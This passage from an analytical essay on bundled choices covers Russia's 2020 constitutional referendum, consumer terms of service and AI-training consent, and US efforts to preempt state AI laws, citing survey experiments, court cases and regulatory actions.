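Hale tried to isolate the effect of a popular clause on the vote. In spring 2021, VTsIOM interviewers telephoned people in St Petersburg and the northern region of Arkhangelsk. They reminded 900 of them that the summer 2020 package had included "some hundred changes", and asked how they would vote on it now. A randomly chosen third heard nothing more about the package. Another third heard one example of the changes, that marriage should be between a man and a woman. The rest heard that the changes let the current president run for another two terms.

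Without an example, 39% said they would vote yes and 48% no. Support was 65% with the marriage example and about 46% with the term-reset example. With about 300 people in each group, the margin of error for each increase is roughly eight points, so the marriage example clearly had an effect, but the term-reset example may have had none.

The marriage example mainly raised support among moral conservatives who did not support Putin. Hale measured moral conservatism with 13 questions on topics such as abortion, women's employment and the role of the Orthodox Church. Among the most conservative non-supporters, the example raised support by an estimated 74 points. It had no effect on the least conservative non-supporters, and it did not reduce support among Putin's own supporters. The clause could therefore lead people who didn't want to vote for Putin to vote for a package that extended his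 rule.

A 26-point rise is a large effect for a few words. Hale's national survey found that 28% of adults were morally conservative and did not support Putin. If 70% of them had switched to yes, support would have risen by about 20 points, so the other 6 or so would have to come from Putin's supporters, from something particular to the two regions, or from chance. Hale expects the national effect to be larger, if anything, because these regions have historically been more liberal than the rest of Russia. But they may also have had more non-supporters to win over, which would make the national effect smaller.

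Some respondents might also have given their view of marriage rather than of the package. Hale replies that 82% supported traditional marriage when asked about it directly, compared with 65% who supported the package. This makes it unlikely that everyone misunderstood the question, though some could have.

A more basic limitation is that all three groups considered the same package. Hale did not ask anyone about a version without the marriage clause, or about the reset alone, so he measured the effect of drawing attention to a clause, not of including it. Many Russians already knew what the package contained. In the national survey, 75% correctly said that it included the marriage clause and 64% that it included the reset. Interviewers also never mentioned both clauses to the same person. This imitated the official campaign, but it means the experiment does not show how many conservatives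 would have voted yes if they had been reminded of both.

The interviews took place about ten months after the vote, and Hale does not claim that the marriage clause won the same share of votes in 2020. His experiment shows that the clause could still win many votes in 2021, when well under half of respondents supported the package without a reminder.

Hale had also planned to test a material benefit, pension indexation. The plan Hale registered before the survey, *Conservative Values and Term Limits* (2021), had a fourth group of about 300 people who would hear about it. The published article reports only three groups and explains that the other 300 people in these regions took part in a different study, so it gives no result for pensions, the benefit closest to the one in the pension example. Chaisty and Whitefield's survey suggests that social benefits attracted more voters than traditional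 values did, but it relies on people's own explanations of their votes.

### Packages that put voters off

An unpopular clause can also lose votes for a package, and it may count for more than a popular one. *All or Nothing* (2026) describes a survey experiment on three American ballot measures from the 2022 elections, each with several provisions. The researchers randomly varied how they asked people about a measure, to learn how people combine their opinions of its provisions into one vote. People gave extra weight to the provisions they disliked, and this negativity bias was strongest on the most complex and least polarised measure.

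In the voting model described earlier, Jones and colleagues assume instead that likes and dislikes count equally, so a voter accepts any bundle in which she likes two measures and dislikes one. If a dislike counted two and a half times as much as a like, she would reject that bundle, and the agenda-setter would have to add a third benefit to win her vote. Giving dislikes more weight protects voters somewhat against harmful bundles, but only when they notice the harm and dislike it. It also makes useful compromises harder to pass.

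The negativity bias gives a government a reason to keep quiet about an unpopular clause, as Russia's did. But the bias doesn't explain why mentioning the reset didn't reduce support in Hale's experiment. Perhaps most people who objected to the reset already had it in mind, or perhaps the reminder also encouraged some of Putin's supporters.

In 2007, Venezuelan voters rejected a package that contained a large benefit, by about 51% to 49%. Hugo Chávez had proposed to shorten the working day from eight hours to six, end the limit on presidential re-election, and make dozens of other changes, including ending the central bank's independence. A 2009 proposal passed with about 55% of the vote. It did not include a shorter working day and dealt only with re-election, ending the limits for mayors and governors as well as the president.

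If the shorter working day had been winning votes for the re-election clause, the 2009 proposal should have been harder to pass without it. Other parts of the 2007 package may have driven away more voters than the shorter day attracted, as a negativity bias would predict. Local politicians' support in 2009 may explain the change in the result just as well. The 2007 defeat does show that a benefit worth two hours a day to many workers was not enough to guarantee a majority, though Chávez might have lost by more without it.

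### Trading democratic rules for policy or party

Elections bundle a candidate's policies with the candidate's conduct. Researchers study how voters weigh the two by showing people pairs of invented candidates and randomly varying their characteristics. If a candidate loses support by taking an undemocratic position, the size of the loss indicates how much people care about that position compared with party or policy.

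In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Graham and Svolik used this method and concluded that only a small fraction of Americans put democratic principles first when they vote. The fraction was smaller among people with stronger party loyalties or more extreme policy views, and when the candidates' policies were further apart. This fits Svolik's earlier model, in which voters tolerate more manipulation from an incumbent when they have more to lose from the other side's policies.

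People may also tolerate undemocratic candidates when their party can't lose. In 2019, Gidengil, Stolle and Bergeron-Boutin asked Americans and Canadians to choose between candidates from their own party (*The partisan nature of support for democratic backsliding*, 2021). People in both countries, whatever their party, were willing to choose candidates who would loosen the restraints that legislatures and courts place on the executive.

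The researchers tested three explanations. A wish to gain an advantage over the other party explained the choices of only one group, strong Republicans in the United States. Policy mattered in both countries, at least on abortion. There was also evidence that people follow their leaders, since Republicans who approved of Donald Trump's presidency were much less likely than other Republicans to punish undemocratic candidates.

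Participants in these experiments could see both what they would gain and which democratic rule was at risk, so a failure to notice the harm can't easily explain their choices. But a candidate who talks about weakening the courts may never manage to do it, and voters may count on other institutions to stop him. People who approve a constitutional amendment that weakens the courts are deciding the matter more directly, so they might be less willing to accept the harm in return for the benefits.

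### One package or many small steps

Voters may also react differently once a politician in office has begun to break democratic rules. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, tested this in January 2024 with a preregistered experiment on 4,234 American adults. Each person read about an invented governor who shared their views on education funding, taxes, immigration and marijuana. The governor also shared their party, except that independents read about a governor from a randomly chosen party. The governor then took six actions, three months apart. After each one, people said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election, which can end an official's term early.

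Three of the four groups read about a governor who took the same six undemocratic actions, in different orders. Yeung ranked the actions using an earlier survey of 1,568 people. The mildest was barring election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities that help run elections. The most serious was a proposal to abolish a bipartisan election commission to give the governor's party more control over elections. The fourth group read about a governor who did controversial things, such as vetoing a bill, without breaking democratic principles.

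| Order of the governor's actions | People | Increase in the rate of deciding on recall, compared with the controversial governor | Never voted for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest first | 1,061 | 37% | 18–19% |
| Most serious first | 1,046 | 81% | 18–19% |
| Mixed | 1,067 | 43% | 18–19% |
| Controversial but not undemocratic | 1,060 | – | 40% |

Respondents turned against the governor more slowly when the mildest action came first. After one action, 30% had voted for recall, compared with 52% when the most serious action came first. After two actions, the figures were 46% and about 68%. By the sixth action the difference had disappeared, and more than 80% of respondents had voted at least once to remove a governor who shared their policy views. A mixed order worked about as well for the governor as a gradual increase in severity.

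These results look more hopeful than Graham and Svolik's, but Yeung's participants had to give up less to defend democracy. They could vote for recall without choosing a replacement, whereas in a contest between parties, rejecting the undemocratic candidate can mean accepting an opponent's policies. A bundle is more like the contest between parties, because voters who reject the loss of rights or oversight must also give up the popular benefits.

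The recall election also remained available throughout the experiment. A real governor might use the early steps to make removal harder, and then even a short delay in voters' reaction could be enough to keep the governor in power. Yeung deliberately left out extreme actions such as abolishing term limits, and people had rated the harm of the included actions between 50 and 68 on a scale from 0 to 100. The results may therefore understate how quickly people would react to an open attempt to stay in power indefinitely.

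The governor in Yeung's experiment offered nothing in return, so the experiment doesn't directly compare gradual erosion with bundling, but it does suggest when each would be useful to a leader. Changes to election administration are easy to spread over several years, and if each step looks minor, the leader may not need to offer a benefit or hold a vote. Permission to run again is harder to divide into steps, so a leader who proposes it openly risks the quick reaction that Yeung found when the most serious action came first. A popular benefit may soften that reaction.

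### When a benefit decides the vote

A popular benefit decides a vote only if the package passes and the harmful part would have failed alone. Suppose h percent of voters would support the harmful part by itself. The rest of the package wins over g percent who would have voted against the harmful part alone, but drives away l percent who would have voted for it. The package then receives h + g − l percent of the vote. The rest of the package is decisive when h is below 50 but h + g − l is above 50.

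In Levada's June poll, about 65% supported the reset (h). The rest of the package gained about 8 points (g) and lost about 3 (l), which gives the 70% support for the whole package. The gain includes a few yes voters who were unsure about the reset. The popular clauses enlarged an existing majority. If only 47% had supported the reset, the same gains and losses would have produced 52% support, and the popular clauses would have decided the vote.

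Even limits on presidential power can lose a package votes. Russia's package also strengthened parliament's role in appointing the government and limited future presidents to two terms. In Chaisty and Whitefield's survey, opposition to these new limits was the second most common reason for voting no. Some of the people who gave that reason might have accepted the reset of Putin's term count by itself.

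Hale's results suggest that g can be much larger than 8 when a benefit strongly appeals to people outside the leader's base and the campaign keeps their attention on it. A harmful bundle is therefore most dangerous when support for the harmful part is already close to half. A leader with a secure majority doesn't need the benefit, though a bigger victory may still be useful to him. If most people strongly oppose the harmful part and know it is there, even a large benefit may not be enough.

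## Terms of service and bundled consent

Customers accept a company's terms of service whenever they open an account, and these contracts are probably the most common bundles. With one click, a user gets something she wants, such as a streaming trial or a chatbot, and also lets the company use her data in ways the service doesn't need. This is bundled consent, and it often includes waivers of legal rights.

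An arbitration clause moves disputes from a public court to a private arbitrator. It often comes with a class action waiver, which stops customers from suing as a group. A company that overcharges a million people by $20 each then has little to fear from them, because hardly anyone will bring a case alone over $20. Many contracts also let the company change the terms later unilaterally.

### How companies obtain agreement

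Most services ask users to agree by pressing a single button. *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) calls this design a clickwrap and shows examples from TikTok, Pinterest and Instagram. The button sits near links to the terms and the privacy policy, and pressing it means accepting both, according to the text beside it. Users don't have to open the links. Some websites treat browsing alone as acceptance.

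A company can also preselect an option, such as sharing data with advertisers, so that anyone who does nothing agrees to it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as valid consent. But a company can get a similar effect with a large "accept" button and a small link to the alternatives.

Refusing the terms usually means losing access. A new user loses little by refusing if there are other services, but an existing user may lose years of photos, messages and contacts. Suppose a service is worth 10 to a new user and a rival without the harmful clause is worth 7. She will accept the clause only if it lowers the service's value to her by less than 3. If moving to the rival a few years later would mean losing another 5, she will accept a clause that lowers the value by almost 8. This is Romer and Rosenthal's point that people accept worse proposals when their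 fallback is worse. Companies therefore have a reason to introduce their worst terms after people have settled in.

The change clause makes it easy to add new terms to a service people already use. The company posts the terms or sends an email, then treats anyone who keeps using the service as having agreed, even if they never responded.

### Disney and the streaming trial

In October 2023 Kanokporn Tangsuan, a doctor with severe allergies to dairy and nuts, died after eating at a restaurant at Disney World in Florida. Her husband, Jeffrey Piccolo, sued the restaurant and Disney's parks division. According to his complaint, the family had repeatedly asked the waiter to confirm that her food was safe.

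Disney asked the court to send Piccolo's wrongful death suit to arbitration, citing the terms of its streaming service (Michigan Public, *Disney backtracks on request to toss wrongful death suit over Disney+ agreement*, 2024). Piccolo had signed up for a month's trial of Disney+ in 2019, and the terms required arbitration of "any dispute" except small claims. Disney's lawyers argued that this covered all disputes with the company or its affiliates, including one over a death at a restaurant. They added that he had accepted similar language when buying park tickets in 2023, and that it was "immaterial" whether he had read any of it.

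Piccolo's lawyers called the argument "preposterous". He was also suing on behalf of his wife's estate, which didn't exist in 2019 and had never agreed to any terms. The lawyers warned that if Disney won, none of its 150 million streaming subscribers could bring a wrongful death case against it before a jury.

Disney gave up the attempt in August 2024, after what ABC News' *Disney drops bid to have allergy-death lawsuit tossed* describes as a swift backlash. It said it would waive its right to arbitration, without admitting that it had no such right, and no judge ruled on whether the clause applied. The case therefore shows how broadly a company may try to apply a clause, but not whether a court would have allowed that.

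People can sensibly ignore arbitration clauses in terms of service, even when the total losses are large. Suppose a clause costs one subscriber in 100,000 an average of $10,000. Each subscriber's expected loss is 10 cents, which isn't worth ten minutes of reading. But among 150 million subscribers, the clause would cost 1,500 people a total of $15 million.

### How few people read the terms

People's own accounts of whether they read contracts are unreliable. In one survey that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite, 65% of people over 50 said that they read privacy policies. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) avoided this problem by using a month of browsing data from 45,091 American households to measure how often visitors to 66 software companies' websites opened the licence agreement.

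Many people visit a software company's website for help with something they already own, so Bakos and colleagues defined a shopper in several ways. People opened the licence in 55 of 120,545 visits of at least two pages to companies that sold software, or about 0.05%. The rate was highest among shoppers who began to pay, of whom 6 in 3,534 (0.17%) opened the licence over the month. People were somewhat more likely to check the licences of small companies and of free software, which suggests that they read more when they have more reason to be suspicious.

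Even these figures overstate how many people read the contract, because Bakos and colleagues counted anyone who opened it for at least one second as a reader. People who opened a paid product's licence spent a median of 29 seconds on it, although the average licence would have taken eight to ten minutes to read.

The researchers left out companies that used clickwraps, which make customers click "I agree" beside the licence or a link to it, so the data don't directly show how many customers read those contracts. But *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler 2012) used similar data and found that more prominent contracts attracted almost no additional readers. Bakos and colleagues (2014) published a larger version of the original study, covering 90 companies, and again found only one or two readers per thousand shoppers. They concluded that the main obstacle is the effort of reading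 and understanding the contract, rather than finding it.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch tested whether people would notice objectionable terms by asking 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, an invented social network. Students could press a button that accepted the privacy policy unread, and 74% did. Everyone then had to open the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read. Students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, with a median of 14 seconds. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. 93% of the students agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

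The 2022 study repeated the test with 500 Americans aged 50 to 86. 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, which let NameDrop turn on a user's camera or microphone at any time without further notice. The terms of service required users to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ", and 83.4% accepted them.

Participants in the later study believed they were reviewing a website before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they may have been less careful than usual. Some may also have seen the kidney clause and agreed anyway, knowing that no court would enforce it. On the other hand, they lost nothing by refusing, because the survey continued whichever button they pressed. Real users lose the service if they refuse, which gives them less reason to look for a problem.

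Shorter terms would help somewhat. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Steinfeld (2016) in which nearly 80% of people shown only a link to a policy agreed without opening it. People who saw the 451-word policy itself spent almost a minute on it, about half the time needed to read it properly.

### Can a few readers protect everyone?

Defenders of standard contracts have long argued that most people don't need to read them. In 1979 Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made what is called the informed-minority argument, that if enough careful buyers compare terms, sellers in a competitive market will offer everyone good terms to keep those buyers. American judges have used similar reasoning. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Judge Frank Easterbrook enforced terms packed inside a software box because he considered them part of the product and thought competition between sellers protects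 buyers.

Whether this works depends on how many careful buyers there are and how much fair terms cost the seller. Suppose 1,000 people want a $100 program, another copy costs nothing to produce, and fair terms would cost the seller $20 per customer. With fair terms the seller earns $80,000. With harsh terms it earns $100 from each customer who still buys, so fair terms earn more only if harsh terms would drive away more than 200 customers.

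The $20 comes from Bakos and colleagues' estimate for one important term, a year of free maintenance and support, which they put at roughly a fifth of a program's price. They found that at most 1.7 in every thousand shoppers read the terms. Even if all of those readers refused to buy, the seller in the example would lose about $170 and save almost $20,000. Readers could protect everyone else only if fair terms cost less than about 17 cents per customer.

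Dropping an arbitration clause might cost a seller that little. Bakos and colleagues mention a similar possibility, but doubt that sellers would change a clause to keep one customer in a thousand. Marotta-Wurgler's later study found that people who read the contract were just as likely to buy when its terms were one-sided. The customers who push sellers toward fairer terms may therefore be even fewer than those who read the contract.

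Bakos and colleagues also found little sign that people learn about bad terms from reviews or news reports. Across 148,552 visits, only three shoppers looked at pages about licence agreements on consumer websites. Software that flags unfair clauses might raise the number of informed buyers without anyone having to read more.

Sellers do seem to show some restraint, however. An earlier study by Marotta-Wurgler of 647 software licences found that almost all were harsher than the law's default rules, but not all went as far as the law allowed. Companies may worry about their reputations, as Disney evidently did, though Bakos and colleagues' data can't measure that effect. Such worries probably deter clauses that would make a shocking story more than they deter small losses spread over millions of people.

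### Why standard contracts exist

A company with millions of customers can't negotiate with each of them. The two NameDrop documents in the 2022 study came to about 12,500 words, or 50 minutes of reading at a typical speed. A million new users would spend more than 800,000 hours reading them before anyone asked for a change. A standard contract avoids most of this work, and some of the savings can reach customers through lower prices or free services.

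Arbitration can also be cheaper and faster than a lawsuit. Bakos and colleagues cite Lucian Bebchuk and Richard Posner's argument that some seemingly unfair terms may protect a company against dishonest customers, and that the company may not enforce them against honest ones. The argument is strongest when a company cares about its reputation and customers can tell others how it treated them, which private arbitration makes harder for them to do.

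Most of these savings come from using the same contract for everyone, not from requiring users to grant every permission to get the service. A company could give all its users one standard contract with a separate choice about advertising, and software could record millions of answers at almost no cost. The company would lose the revenue from people who said no.

Courts and legislatures can also ban a harmful clause. American courts may refuse to enforce a term they consider "unconscionable", meaning that the customer had no meaningful choice and the term is extremely one-sided. California courts used this rule against class action waivers, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that federal arbitration law overrides such state rules. A ban protects people who never read the contract, but it also prevents others from accepting the clause in exchange for a lower price.

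### Separate consent in Europe

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), addresses bundled consent in Article 7(4). When regulators and judges decide whether someone consented freely, they must take "utmost account" of whether the company made its service conditional on consent to data use that the service doesn't need. Like the SEC's unbundling rules for company ballots, this is meant to let people accept one thing without accepting another.

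An online shop needs a customer's address to deliver a parcel but doesn't need to sell it to advertisers. Even fairly clear cases can take years to settle. In 2026 Norway, which also applies the GDPR, fined the electronics retailer Elkjøp 20 million kroner (about €1.8 million) over forced consent in its loyalty club. Hanff (2026) writes in *I told them forced consent was unlawful* that he had warned the company five years earlier.

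Free services are a harder case because advertising pays for them. Germany's competition authority had barred Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, from combining users' data from different sources without their consent. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the dispute that a company's dominance doesn't automatically make users' consent invalid, but does count against its validity. Users must be able to refuse particular data uses without giving up the whole service, so the company must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

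In November 2023 Meta told European users to either consent to personalised advertising or pay for a monthly subscription without ads. Critics call this "consent or pay". Fortune (2024) quotes Meta's defence that the subscription "follows the direction of the highest court in Europe".

A fee lets users refuse the data use, but those who consent might have refused if refusing were free. Meta first charged €9.99 a month on the web and cut this to €5.99 a year later. Someone willing to pay up to €8 a month to avoid the data use would have consented at the first price and subscribed at the second. Her consent at €9.99 would show only that she preferred the data use to paying that much.

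### The dispute over "consent or pay"

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms, requires them to get consent before combining a user's data between services and to offer anyone who refuses a less personalised but equivalent service. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for breaking this rule by making users choose between consenting and paying, as SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) reports.

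Meta added a free option with less personalised ads in November 2024. But users could reach it only after choosing between ads and no ads and then passing a screen that told them they were "all set". BEUC's *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), a report by Europe's main consumer organisation, argues that most people probably stopped at that screen. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) described a planned redesign as an "effective choice" and said the Commission would seek evidence on how many people used it. Meta removed the screen in that redesign, in January 2026.

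BEUC thinks the redesign still steers people towards full data use. Users still have to choose ads before they see the less personalised option, and the personalised one is probably preselected for many of them. Ad breaks may also interrupt browsing for those who switch. BEUC argues that Meta doesn't have to add these breaks just because it has less data.

Meta may still have an economic reason for the ad breaks. If less personalised ads earn half as much, Meta would need to show twice as many, or more intrusive ones, to earn the same revenue. An "equivalent" service could therefore require Meta to accept lower profits. Barczentewicz, in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*, criticises the Commission for being willing to ignore such costs. The Commission's approach makes sense if the aim is to let people refuse without a penalty, but someone then has to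 pay for the service.

Meta (2026) says it "fundamentally disagrees" with the 2025 decision and has appealed, although it changed the design after further talks with the Commission. Check My Ads' *Open Letter DMA vs Meta* (2026), which the privacy group noyb also signed, calls on the Commission to fine Meta periodically until it complies, and argues that even ads based on very little personal data need a legal basis. By 2026, Europeans had a free alternative to full personalisation, and the dispute had moved on to how Meta presents that alternative and how much worse it is allowed to be than the fully personalised version.

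European regulators, including the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, have also begun to address design more generally. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) cover systems that choose what users see on a platform. Under the guidelines, platforms should present the options with and without profiling equally and not nudge users towards profiling. While someone uses the option without profiling, the platform should also stop collecting data to profile them.

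Another tactic is to keep asking until people agree. In October 2026 national governments in the EU Council agreed on a proposal to make websites wait four months before asking again for consent to cookies, the small files that can track visitors. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Parliament had not yet taken a position. The proposal would also let websites use some advertising cookies without consent, including those that limit how often someone sees an ad, so people would see fewer requests partly because companies would need less permission.

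### Permission to train AI

Companies that develop AI have a strong reason to ask for more data, and many already have contracts with millions of users. In 2023 the video-call company Zoom changed its terms to give itself broad rights over customers' content, including the right to train AI on it. Few people noticed until August, when press reports led to an outcry. Zoom first promised not to train AI on calls and chats without consent. But whoever ran an account could turn on an AI feature for a whole meeting, and other participants then had to accept it or leave. Within days Zoom changed the terms again and ruled out using calls, chats and shared files to train AI models at all.

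In February 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned that it could be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using people's data for AI training and tell them only through a hidden, retroactive change to its terms. The warning created no new rule, and it concerned secrecy more than bundling. A company could still openly ask for the same permission and deny access to anyone who refused.

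In August 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, asked people with free and individual paid accounts to let it train models on their new or resumed chats. The notice to existing users had a large button to accept the updated terms and a smaller switch to allow training, which was on by default. Users could turn the switch off and keep Claude, so this was not a strict bundle. But anyone who pressed the button without noticing the switch also agreed to training. Allowing training also let Anthropic keep chats for up to five years instead of 30 days, and users had no separate choice about how long their chats were kept.

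OpenAI likewise trains on individual users' ChatGPT conversations unless they turn a setting off. When it introduced this setting in 2023, people who refused training also lost their saved chat history, though OpenAI later separated the two. In 2025, Google still required Gemini app users who wanted to keep their chat history to let it use their chats to improve its services. An app can save a conversation without training on it, so this bundle had little technical justification.

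These companies generally don't train on business customers' data by default. Businesses have lawyers read their contracts and can take large orders elsewhere. The informed-minority argument assumes that sellers can't tell careful buyers from careless ones and so must offer both the same terms. An AI company can offer businesses and individuals different contracts, so the businesses' caution does little to protect individuals.

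A single conversation is worth very little to an AI company, so people may lose little by sharing theirs. But millions of conversations could help a leading company improve its product faster than smaller rivals can. If those rivals fell behind, users would give up more by refusing the leader's next set of terms.

### Leaving a service and changing its terms

A bundled contract is less dangerous than a bundled constitutional change when users have good alternatives, because a user who dislikes the contract can leave, whereas a voter who loses a referendum has to live under the new constitution unless she emigrates. The ability to leave protects users much less when every competitor uses the same clause, or when their friends and customers are all on one network.

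But no user can amend the contract. Legislators can propose changes to a bill, and although voters can't change a referendum, a majority can defeat it for everyone. If 60% of the people offered a contract refuse it, the other 40% are still bound by it. The company changes its terms only if it loses enough money or goodwill, as Zoom feared it would. To defeat the terms for everyone, users would have to organise a boycott, and each of them would do better to keep the service while others boycotted it.

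The right to leave also doesn't protect people who never accepted the contract. Disney tried to apply a man's subscriber agreement to his late wife's estate. Similarly, someone who pastes a friend's message into a chatbot may give the company permission to train on it, and the friend has no account to close.

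## AI laws that join popular measures to limits on oversight

Laws can protect people who never accepted an AI company's terms. In the United States, most AI-specific laws come from the states, and since 2025 members of Congress have tried several times to override them, which lawyers call preemption. How much oversight preemption removes depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress passes an equally strict federal law, companies have one set of rules instead of fifty, and the public loses little. If Congress replaces them with nothing, only general laws remain, such as those against fraud.

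### The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the large package that Jones and Christakis had criticised before Congress wrote it. The bill dealt mostly with taxes and spending, but it would also have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counts nearly 100 state AI laws that would remain in force without the moratorium. Tene writes in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* that it would also have halted more than 1,000 bills in state legislatures.

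House members had no separate vote on the moratorium, which took up two pages of a bill more than a thousand pages long. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill but said in June that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. Her vote alone could have defeated the bill, although party leaders might then have found another vote for it.

The moratorium also had open supporters. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had suggested the idea at a hearing, and some technology leaders welcomed it, according to WPLN. They argued that dozens of different state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. Opponents called it a gift to an industry that wanted to avoid accountability. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that most Republican governors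 opposed it, so the dispute did not simply follow party lines.

Putting the moratorium in a budget bill meant that it could pass the Senate with a simple majority, whereas 41 of the 100 senators can block most bills. But senators can object to any provision in this kind of budget bill that has little to do with the budget, and a ban on enforcing state laws was vulnerable to that objection. On 5 June the Commerce Committee released a version that would require states to suspend their AI laws if they took a share of $500 million in new federal broadband money.

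The moratorium was bundled twice, because senators would accept or refuse it along with a whole budget, and each state would then accept or refuse it along with broadband money. The new money averaged only $10 million per state, so a state that valued its AI laws could have turned it down. But opponents feared that the wording also put at risk the states' shares of an existing $42 billion broadband programme, which would have made refusing much more expensive.

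Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated with Cruz over a shorter moratorium of five years. Her state had recently passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. According to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*, Cruz said their agreement protected children and creative artists and would have "passed easily", but Blackburn withdrew because of "problems with the language". EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) recounts that by the end of the same day she was a lead sponsor of an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether.

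The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep the moratorium. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51–50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie. The House approved it 218–214, and Trump signed it on 4 July, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* records.

### What the 99–1 vote reveals

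Budget bills go through a "vote-a-rama", a long session in which senators can force votes on one amendment after another. This let senators vote on the moratorium separately, which House members never got to do. The result shows that the moratorium could not pass by itself that night and that the budget could pass without it. If senators had been able to vote only on the whole bill, the moratorium might well have become law.

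The moratorium might also have defeated the whole bill. The Senate passed the bill 51–50, so one Republican changing sides over the moratorium would have blocked it, and Greene had already threatened to vote no when it returned to the House.

The vote doesn't show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI, since even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. Republicans held 53 seats, so with Democrats united against the moratorium, four Republican defectors could defeat it. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) describes a "small rebellion" that was enough to do so. After that, other Republicans had nothing to gain by voting for a measure that was going to fail and that their own governors opposed.

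Opponents of the moratorium had different reasons. Republican dissenters mentioned deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass protections for children and privacy before it stopped states from acting. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, praised state consumer protection laws but also said the vote would let Congress work on a national framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Some of the 99 might therefore have accepted preemption in exchange for federal rules, which the moratorium did not offer.

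### From the defence bill to federal safety rules

Later in 2025, at Trump's urging, Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the defence bill. Congress passes this bill every year, and few members want to be responsible for its failure. The leaders gave up in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the effort a "rushed attempt to sneak preemption through Congress". John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said both sides were "kind of dug in".

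That month Trump signed an executive order directing officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. The order restored, without a vote in Congress, the link between broadband money and state AI laws that the Senate had removed.

In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that place "undue burdens" on AI but to keep general laws that protect children and consumers. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argued that states should not regulate how companies develop AI, because development crosses state borders and affects national security. This is a reasonable argument for national rules, but not for having few of them. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks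 State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that the technology industry praised the plan, while lawmakers in states with strict AI laws criticised it.

In June, three House Republicans and three House Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that offered much more in return. Their Great American AI Act was 269 pages long, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It combined rules on catastrophic risks from the most advanced ("frontier") AI models with programmes for workers, research and cybersecurity. It also renewed a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. Political disputes had delayed that renewal.

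The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the public would have lost, for example, the protection of a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which suggests replacing those laws more than repealing them.

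Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called its safety framework the best yet proposed at the federal level, but thought its preemption so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written. He wanted Congress to fix the bill, so his verdict is a rare case of an expert saying which of a bundle's two main parts he would accept on its own and which he would refuse.

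The sponsors then narrowed the preemption. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Obernolte said it would protect Americans while giving developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions". By September, Senate negotiators were working on another package. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

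Neither part of these packages clearly has a majority by itself, unlike in the earlier example of the pension and the courts. The Senate had rejected preemption without federal rules, and the White House was sceptical of strict rules for companies. A package may be the only way to pass either part, so these bills look more like logrolling than a rider. The deal gives safety advocates national rules and companies relief from state ones. People in states with strict laws could still lose, especially if the federal rules are weaker than expected or Congress fails to update them.

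### Anthropic's draft bill

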